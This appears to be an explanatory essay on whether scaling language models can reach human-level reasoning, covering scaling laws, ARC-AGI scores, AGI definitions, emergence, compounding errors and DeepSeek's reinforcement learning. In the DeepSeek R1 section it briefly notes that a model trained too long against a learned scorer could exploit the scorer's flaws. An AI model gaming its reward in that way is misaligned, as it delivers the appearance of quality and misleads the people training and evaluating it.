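# Whether scaling language models will close the gap to human reasoning

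## What is being asked when people ask whether scaling will close the gap?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. People now use them to write software, work on mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers have improved them largely by scaling, which at its simplest means training a bigger model on more data with more computing power. Each generation has solved problems that the previous one could not. Some researchers and company heads expect scaling to eventually produce machines that reason as well as people do. Others think the models work so differently from a human mind that part of the gap will remain however big they get.

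The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides use "scaling" to mean two different things and "the gap" to mean at least three.

### What a language model is

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation, thousands of times for a long answer.

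The calculation depends on parameters, adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model, rather than on hand-written rules of grammar or arithmetic. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Nearly all large models use a design from 2017 called the transformer. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" stands for. The final list gives the probabilities for the next token.

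The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm nudges every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, sketches what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character (one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer). Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space appears about every five characters, lowers it to about 5. Knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and at around 2 the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny while the content becomes harder to learn. Using "he" and "she" correctly lowers the loss by less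 than 0.02 bits. People score about 0.7, and according to Branwen the last reductions come from knowing such things as that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. The numbers are rough, but they show why someone would expect a text predictor to learn about the world.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text plausibly, but its answers can be wrong. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The kind that matters most here uses checkable tasks, where the model is rewarded if its final answer passes an automatic check, such as comparison with a known solution or a test for code. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The computing power they use while answering is called inference compute.

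### Narrow and broad scaling

Scaling in the narrow sense means enlarging the model, the data and the computing power while keeping the method fixed. Scaling in the broad sense means using more computing power at any stage, including during reinforcement learning and while the model works on an answer. The two can produce very different results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

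Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around the puzzles, solving them takes no language or specialist knowledge, only notions that children have before about the age of four, such as "object" and simple counting.

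On the ARC-AGI test, narrow scaling barely raised scores, while broad scaling closed most of the gap with people. The Decoder reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, and GPT-4.5, a far larger model, reached only about 10%, compared with more than 95% for people. A preview of OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of thought before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet concluded in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data "is not enough".

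The o3 figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and the version it later released scored 60.8%. The same table of results, in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, has a cleaner comparison. xAI's Grok 3, which does not reason before answering, scored 5.5%, while the smaller Grok 3 Mini, which does, scored 16.5%. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes reaching 50% with GPT-4o itself. That gain must have come from how the model was used, since the model had not grown.

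Some gains fit neither meaning of scaling. A better harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions, can raise a score with no further training. Infobae reports that in November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% on a newer ARC test with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, complains that companies now rely on this sort of conventional programming while telling the public that the models simply grow. He is partly right, but the best score with the minimal harness also rose, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November, which the harness cannot explain.

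### Three gaps

One gap concerns which problems a model can solve at all, given plenty of attempts and computing power. Headline scores usually measure this gap. It can close even when the model costs far more than a person. The o3 preview's best run, on the 400 public grid puzzles, cost an estimated $1,900 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

The gap can also be one of reliability and range. A person who can do a job can usually do it again and handle the easy tasks around it. Models often perform at expert level on some tasks but fail at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged ability. The same expensive o3 run left about 9% of the public puzzles unsolved, and people found those straightforward. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the technology is "absolutely superhuman at many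 tasks" but still struggles with some very basic ones. Small failure rates also compound. If a model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

The remaining gap is in sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to acquire a skill. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that its writer drove for 50 supervised hours before getting a licence. Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model but has the same problem, has driven more than 200 million miles. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, concedes the difference in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, calling it a genuine puzzle that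 models need trillions of tokens when no human sees trillions of words. But he guesses that it doesn't matter. He suggests that pretraining does part of the work that evolution did for the human brain, and that a trained model adapts quickly to whatever is in the text it is given.

If he is right, the gap in solved problems could close while the gap in sample efficiency stays wide. Slow learning would matter little in work with millions of recorded examples, but it would matter more in a new job with only a dozen.

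### Why there is no agreed definition of human-level

A system that closed the gap would usually be called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the meaning of that term was unsettled from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose definition stressed learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. A system could meet Gubrud's definition in many workplaces but fail the book's because it couldn't learn to solve such problems.

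Later attempts at a precise definition have not produced agreement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of intelligence testing, weights each at 10%, and adapts the tests people take. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Only 100% counts as AGI, so that zero alone would rule it out. Four months later, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also declared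 AGI achieved, on the modest test of an AI agent creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

Calling a model "human-level" involves several choices that evidence about models does not settle. One is which humans to compare it with. Burnell and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is a lower bar than Hendrycks's well-educated adult. Another is whether exceptional strength in one area makes up for a serious weakness in another. A third is whether to test the model alone or the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, though they admit this is a bit like finding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

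The argument over scaling depends most on whether we judge reasoning by its results alone or also by its process. Burnell and colleagues deliberately judge only what a system accomplishes, not how. By that standard, a model that reaches good answers in a way humans don't has closed the gap. Someone who thinks reasoning is a particular kind of process will reject that standard, so test scores alone will not change their mind.

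### Where the claim came from

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into a program, which improved for a while and then stalled, and a cruder method that could use more computing power overtook it. In chess that method was massive search, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The losing researchers objected, correctly, that people didn't play chess this way, but search still won. However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a limited precedent for reasoning in general.

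Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" does not discuss language models, and its ending does not describe them well. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but pretraining teaches a model what people have already discovered and written down. This makes it less surprising that he later publicly praised Marcus for his long campaign on the limits of these models.

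Branwen applied the idea to language models after GPT-3 appeared. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and used much the same approach, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. His strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to handle all the data. (He credited DeepMind with a weaker version, in which people must still invent the right algorithms part by part and then make each part big.)

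Branwen's argument for the strong version starts from the limits of memorisation. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for addition, so at first it memorises. But the internet contains far too many sums to store. Past some point, predicting them with the procedure takes less space, and training favours it. Branwen also had doubts. Learning subtle things this way might take more text than exists, or models might go on improving only at surface features indefinitely. He wrote an imagined dialogue in which he was asked what larger models would learn, and he answered that he didn't know.

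Amodei dates his version of the scaling hypothesis to 2017, in a document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in February 2026 he told Patel that he still holds it. The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of engineering measures that keep training numerically stable. Predicting text is one such objective and reaching a goal through reinforcement learning is another, so his hypothesis was about broad scaling from the start. He reports that performance now climbs with more reinforcement learning as it did with more pretraining.

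That breadth makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Chollet took o3 as proof that further progress depends on new ideas. Amodei can count the same model as a success for scaling, because his list already included a training objective that works at scale. Strong evidence against his hypothesis would be a skill that models still lack after developers have put a great deal of computing power and varied data into training for it.

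### The opposing claim

Those who claim a difference in kind reply that models produce answers by a process unlike human reasoning, so making them better imitators need not make them reason as humans do. They can accept that models improve with scale, that their output increasingly resembles the work of someone thinking, and that a perfect predictor of human text would probably have to reason. But no real training run produces a perfect predictor. People wrote the training text by thinking about the world, whereas training sets the model's parameters to match the words. Many internal procedures could match those words about equally well, and some of them would differ from reasoning on a problem unlike anything in the text. Nobody can tell from the loss alone which procedure a model has acquired, because the rare hard cases hardly affect it.

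An early version of this question appears in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from the GPT-3 period. It predicted that bigger models would get better at abstract reasoning only in that they would more readily produce text that sounds like it, and that little would come of this. The second prediction has held up poorly, but people still argue about the first.

Marcus calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" and wants hybrid systems with specialised parts. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view of models as imitators its most famous label, "stochastic parrots", for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Chollet distinguishes stored skill from the ability to adapt to something new, though he credited o3 with some of that ability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language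 models alone will not reach human level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the age of scaling has given way to another age of research. Both are quoted in Transformer.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has made it harder to call language models imitators. When the reward depends on the final answer, a model gets nothing for sounding like it is reasoning if the answer is wrong. Critics can still point to tasks that have no automatic check. Amodei puts the chance of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years at 90%, but the one fundamental doubt he admits to concerns tasks of this kind, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

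## What does scaling improve, and how do small gains add up?

Scaling in the narrow sense directly improves only text prediction. Researchers can forecast that improvement closely, but they are much worse at forecasting what a better predictor will be able to do. Much of the argument about reasoning depends on how better prediction translates into new abilities.

### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss falls as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the model's size multiplies the loss by the same number, in this case 0.95. At a fixed size, the ratio of the network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss.

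A 5% improvement per doubling is slow. At that rate, a model would have to be about 9,000 times larger to halve the loss, given enough data. Halving it would take about a million times as much computing power. Still, the trend held over many orders of magnitude, which is why companies could plan around it.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. With ten times the computing power, the model should grow 5.5-fold and the training text only 1.8-fold. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the earlier result partly to the schedule by which training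 makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for long and short runs, which made the short runs look worse than necessary and led the team to undervalue data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and beat it on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The finding is usually summarized as 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who also has to pay for millions of answers may prefer a smaller model trained for longer.

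Their formula for the loss is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. A and B set the size of these penalties, while a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

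For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so that improvement takes a hundred times as much.

This loss is measured per token and in natural logarithms, so it isn't comparable with the bits per character in Branwen's sketch. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. The gain looks small for a hundredfold increase because most of the loss is the fixed floor E, which no training can remove. The part above the floor fell by half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Small differences in loss can also go with noticeable differences in performance. The same formula gives a loss of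 about 1.99 for Gopher, only 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla was clearly the better model.

The constants are less certain than they looked. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which put Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97 and the tenfold version's at about 1.89. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used.

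Hoffmann's team had also reported an implausibly small margin of error, which would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the chart and found a margin more than forty times wider, but still found that size and data should grow together. It also gave a higher estimate of the lowest achievable loss. If the refit is right, Chinchilla was already closer to the best possible predictor than the first formula implied, and there was less loss left to remove.

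### Why the loss does not predict reasoning

Rare hard cases hardly affect the loss, because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 can only be predicted by working something out. A model that raised the probability it gave those tokens from 1% to 90% would have acquired a real skill, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.00045. The hundredfold increase in computing power above lowered the loss by 0.12, so nobody would notice the new skill from the change in average loss.

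A 0.12 drop in loss could also come from slightly better guesses about names, spelling and style across all text, with no change in how the model handles a proof. The formula has no term for what kind of text improved. To predict which reasoning tasks will become possible, researchers must also measure how loss relates to success on each task.

People have guessed wrongly about it even when they knew the models well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe a test called Word in Context, which checks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Then Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, passed clearly above chance with the same basic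 design as GPT-3. The developers had taken a shortage of scale for a flaw in the method. (This doesn't show that every failure will go the same way, but it is a reason to distrust confident diagnoses from a single model.)

### Multiplying the chances

Small failure rates compound over a chain of reasoning. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The chain has even odds of success when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step when errors are rare.

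| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | about 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | about 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 99% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one correct answer on a hundred-question test of single steps, but it would make the chain ten times longer. Three well-known arguments about language models depend on this calculation but reach quite different conclusions because they vary different parts of it.

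### Sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. They report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored almost nothing on arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, and that scores jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking models for intermediate steps began to help on maths word problems only at around 100 billion parameters.

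If abilities really appear this way, a model's failures are weak evidence of how its successor will perform. The next model might suddenly be able to reason about things that earlier models couldn't.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer might be marked correct only if every digit is right. If larger models get each digit right 20%, 50%, 80% and then 95% of the time, their scores on whole sums are 0.03%, 3%, 33% and 77%. A graph of these scores seems to show an ability appearing suddenly, even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

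The three researchers then scored actual answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways. Under all-or-nothing marking, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers appeared suddenly as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the wrong characters in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were above chance. The original tests had too few questions to show this. Across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence.

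Wei's team had already raised this possibility but thought it incomplete, because they had also seen jumps in multiple-choice tests, where an answer isn't a long string of digits. Schaeffer's team partly answered this by pointing out that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. If the probability a model gives the right option rises from 24% to 26%, its answer can change from wrong to right. When they used a score based on the probabilities instead, the jumps they checked in Google's LaMDA models disappeared. But Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) claims to find abrupt changes in small models even with continuous measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a convincing case for emergence should hold up when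 the scoring rule or prompt changes and when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and should ideally identify a mechanism inside the large model that small ones lack. Few of the claims from 2022 met this standard.

Schaeffer's critique is a strong argument against the idea that something mysterious happens at a certain size, but it does less to help us predict what larger models will be able to do. A person who needs a correct sum has no use for one with four correct digits out of five, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. To forecast when that score will rise, we need the accuracy per digit, or per step of a proof, which we can't get from the scaling laws.

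### LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate

LeCun kept p fixed and let the answer grow longer. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means writing one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. He conceded in tweets reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, that training could reduce e, but he denied that it could eliminate the problem and wanted models that do not write token by token.

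With an error rate of one token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. The algebra is correct, and it is a direct argument that scaling won't close the gap, because months of human work involve far more steps than any fixed error rate would allow.

The slide, as reproduced by PPC Land, included the condition "assuming independence of errors". The definition of e implies a second condition, that an answer never returns to the correct set after leaving it. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself. LeCun has not softened his conclusion, and Brown University (2026) reports that he called the industry's bet on language models reaching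 human level "complete BS".

### The same arithmetic as a reason for optimism

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumptions as LeCun but fixes the success rate at 50% and calculates how long a task a model can finish as its accuracy per step improves. To complete 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps at that rate, a model needs accuracies per step of about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2, which would look like stalling progress on a test of single steps, yet each gain doubles the length of the task the model can finish.

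The calculation does not show whether accuracy per step will keep rising, or how much compute a rise would take. Suppose the error rate per step halved with each hundredfold increase in training compute, as the avoidable part of the loss does in Hoffmann's formula. The length of task a model could complete would then only double with each hundredfold increase. Nobody has established that errors per step follow the loss in this way, but the example shows that longer tasks could require far more compute. Measured time horizons have grown faster than this example would suggest, so something besides narrow scaling has probably been reducing the errors.

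Sinha and colleagues tested whether models behave as the formula assumes, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them not to write out intermediate work. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

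Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models completed many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the smaller ones already had everything they needed to perform a single turn. Scaling therefore improved reliability, and the benefit showed no sign of tailing off within the range of sizes tested. The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

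Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer. To find the rest of the cause, the researchers edited the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a text predictor continues text in the same vein, so wrong sums tend to be followed by more wrong sums. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes. Greater size had therefore fixed the problem with long text but not self-conditioning.

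Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to simply continue the text, or the model may work out each turn afresh because its reasoning from previous turns is no longer in its context.

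They also measured how many additions a model could perform in one turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Without intermediate steps, no model tested managed more than six, even those with hundreds of billions of parameters. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before answering, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

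A pocket calculator could do this task, while real work also involves choices. Sinha and colleagues accept that success here is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of software agents, including online shopping. Their experiment is most useful as a warning against treating a failure at step 200 as proof that a model can't reason. The model may know the right procedure and have made a mistake in carrying it out.

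### Are errors independent and permanent?

A model's errors within an answer are not independent. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) gives an example from multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so 47 times 83 must end in 1 because 7 times 3 is 21. Yet the models tested got the last digit right less often when the preceding digits of the answer were wrong.

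*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model of how this could build up, in which each error raises the chance of the next. If the error rate started at 0.1% and grew by a factor of 1.01 at every step, it would reach about 2% after 300 steps. These numbers are only illustrative, and the paper does not fit them to data.

Self-conditioning doesn't change LeCun's calculation, even though it sounds worse for language models than what he describes. He counts an answer as lost at the first mistake, and the chance of finishing without one doesn't depend on what happens after a mistake. Self-conditioning matters because it makes recovery harder.

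Correlated errors can also raise the success rate. A model might misunderstand 30% of problems and get every step of those wrong, but get every step of the others right. Its accuracy per step would be 70%, so the formula would predict almost no success on twenty-step problems, but the model would solve 70% of them. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) concludes that the true success rate can be above or below p^n, and treats the formula as an aid to intuition rather than a precise bound.

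Tokens also differ in how much risk they carry. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separates a small number of consequential tokens, where the answer can go wrong, from the many that merely complete a phrase. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 consequential ones, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The answer will be right 82% of the time. An answer ten times as long with 40 consequential tokens will be right 67% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula would give about 13%. The benefit depends on consequential tokens becoming rarer as answers get longer. That seems reasonable for an essay with a lot of explanation, but less so for a long calculation in which every digit matters.

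The assumption that mistakes are permanent matters more. A model can leave the set of correct answers and return to it, as when it writes "wait, that can't be right" and goes back. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a check catches nine out of ten errors and triggers another attempt, the remaining error rate is about 0.1%. The length at which the model has an even chance of finishing without an uncorrected error then rises from 69 steps to nearly 700. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to nearly 7,000. Each extra check allows a chain about ten times longer, so the number of checks per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the length. Accuracy therefore need not decay exponentially with length, even though each token still has some chance of being wrong.

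That calculation depends on the checks being independent. A model that misreads a requirement while writing will probably misread it while checking, so five such checks may catch few more errors than one. Running a program or testing a number in the original equation is better, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment of its own answer. In Sinha's experiment, telling models to verify their answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. Removing the earlier turns from the text did reduce it, which suggests that backtracking works best when the faulty part is actually deleted. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone even if the agent detects them afterwards.

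Miranda (2026), who also worked on the emergence critique, accepts the algebra in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* and suggests that experiments could settle the remaining disagreement by testing whether a formula with recoverable errors fits real systems better than (1−e)^n. Sinha's results already count against the simple version of LeCun's argument for models that think before answering. The argument still describes a model that answers without checking on a task where every step matters, but it doesn't prove that token-by-token writing must fail on long tasks.

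### Does reasoning improve with size?

Given this arithmetic, whether scaling closes the gap depends on whether models keep getting more accurate at individual reasoning steps. There is little recent evidence on how much model size alone contributes, partly because the newest models differ in training as well as in size.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) analysed two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they produced more than 25,000 chains of thought. Anderson counted the independent directions needed to describe most of the variation in the lists of numbers the models computed for each token. For legal problems, the count fell from 501 in the small model to 274 in the large one, and the paths from question to answer became more alike. The count barely changed for science, from 237 to 235, and stayed at 501 for mathematics. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises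 reasoning in some subjects but not in others.

If that held up, whether scaling improves reasoning would depend on the subject. But these measurements describe the form of the internal activity, not whether the answers were right, so a model could become much better at mathematics while the number stayed the same. The two models also differed in release (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) as well as size, and two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

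*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 papers and finds that larger models generally reason better, but that size alone doesn't make their reasoning robust. Their performance still changes with the wording of a problem and with how much it differs from familiar examples. The survey also reports that many reasoning behaviours appear only when a large enough model also has suitable instruction training and prompting.

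## What did training models to work step by step add, and is it still scaling?

In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning before answering increased how much a model could do in one turn far more than making the model larger did. Most of that improvement came from a change in training, and people disagree about whether it supports or weakens the case for scaling.

### Why writing out the steps helps

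A transformer runs its layers once for every token it produces, so if it has to answer immediately, it does about as much calculation for a hard question as for an easy one. Writing out steps gives it more passes through the layers and keeps intermediate results in the text, where it can use them later. To multiply 47 by 83, a model can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and that 47 × 3 is 141, and then it only has to add the two results.

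Large models could do some step-by-step work before anyone trained them for it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often made them write out their working and answer more accurately. But a pretrained model imitates the working that people publish, which leaves out most of their failed attempts. Developers could pay people to write fuller examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that this is hard to do on a large scale and limits the model to human methods. DeepSeek instead rewarded correct answers without prescribing how the model should reach them.

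### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples. Each training step began with 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the answers differed. A program then checked each answer by comparing its final number with the known solution or by running its code against a set of tests. The model received a reward for a correct answer and for putting the working and the answer between the right markers, but not for the content of the working.

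The algorithm then compared each answer with the others to the same question, using a score called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer were correct, it would score about +3.9. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, so it reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. It also limits how much one batch can change the model, and penalises drift from a recent copy of the model.

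If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek's method can therefore only teach a model from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers to about 208,000 different questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. It checked its work more often and tried other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly wrote "wait" far more often. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

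R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the more polished model, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. To improve R1 at tasks such as writing, where no simple program can recognise a good answer, DeepSeek also trained another neural network to score answers for helpfulness. It used those scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 training steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. It did not use such networks to reward maths and code. The method is therefore most reliable where correctness is easy to check, which covers only part of what people mean by reasoning.

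### Buying accuracy with inference compute

A model that reasons before answering can use more computing power by writing a longer chain of thought or by making several attempts. When DeepSeek took R1-Zero's most common answer from 16 attempts, its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, but this used 16 times as much inference compute.

Extra attempts help most when the answers can be checked. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. One success is enough if a test can identify it. Otherwise, the model or its user has to choose among the answers, and voting only works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time will become less accurate with more votes.

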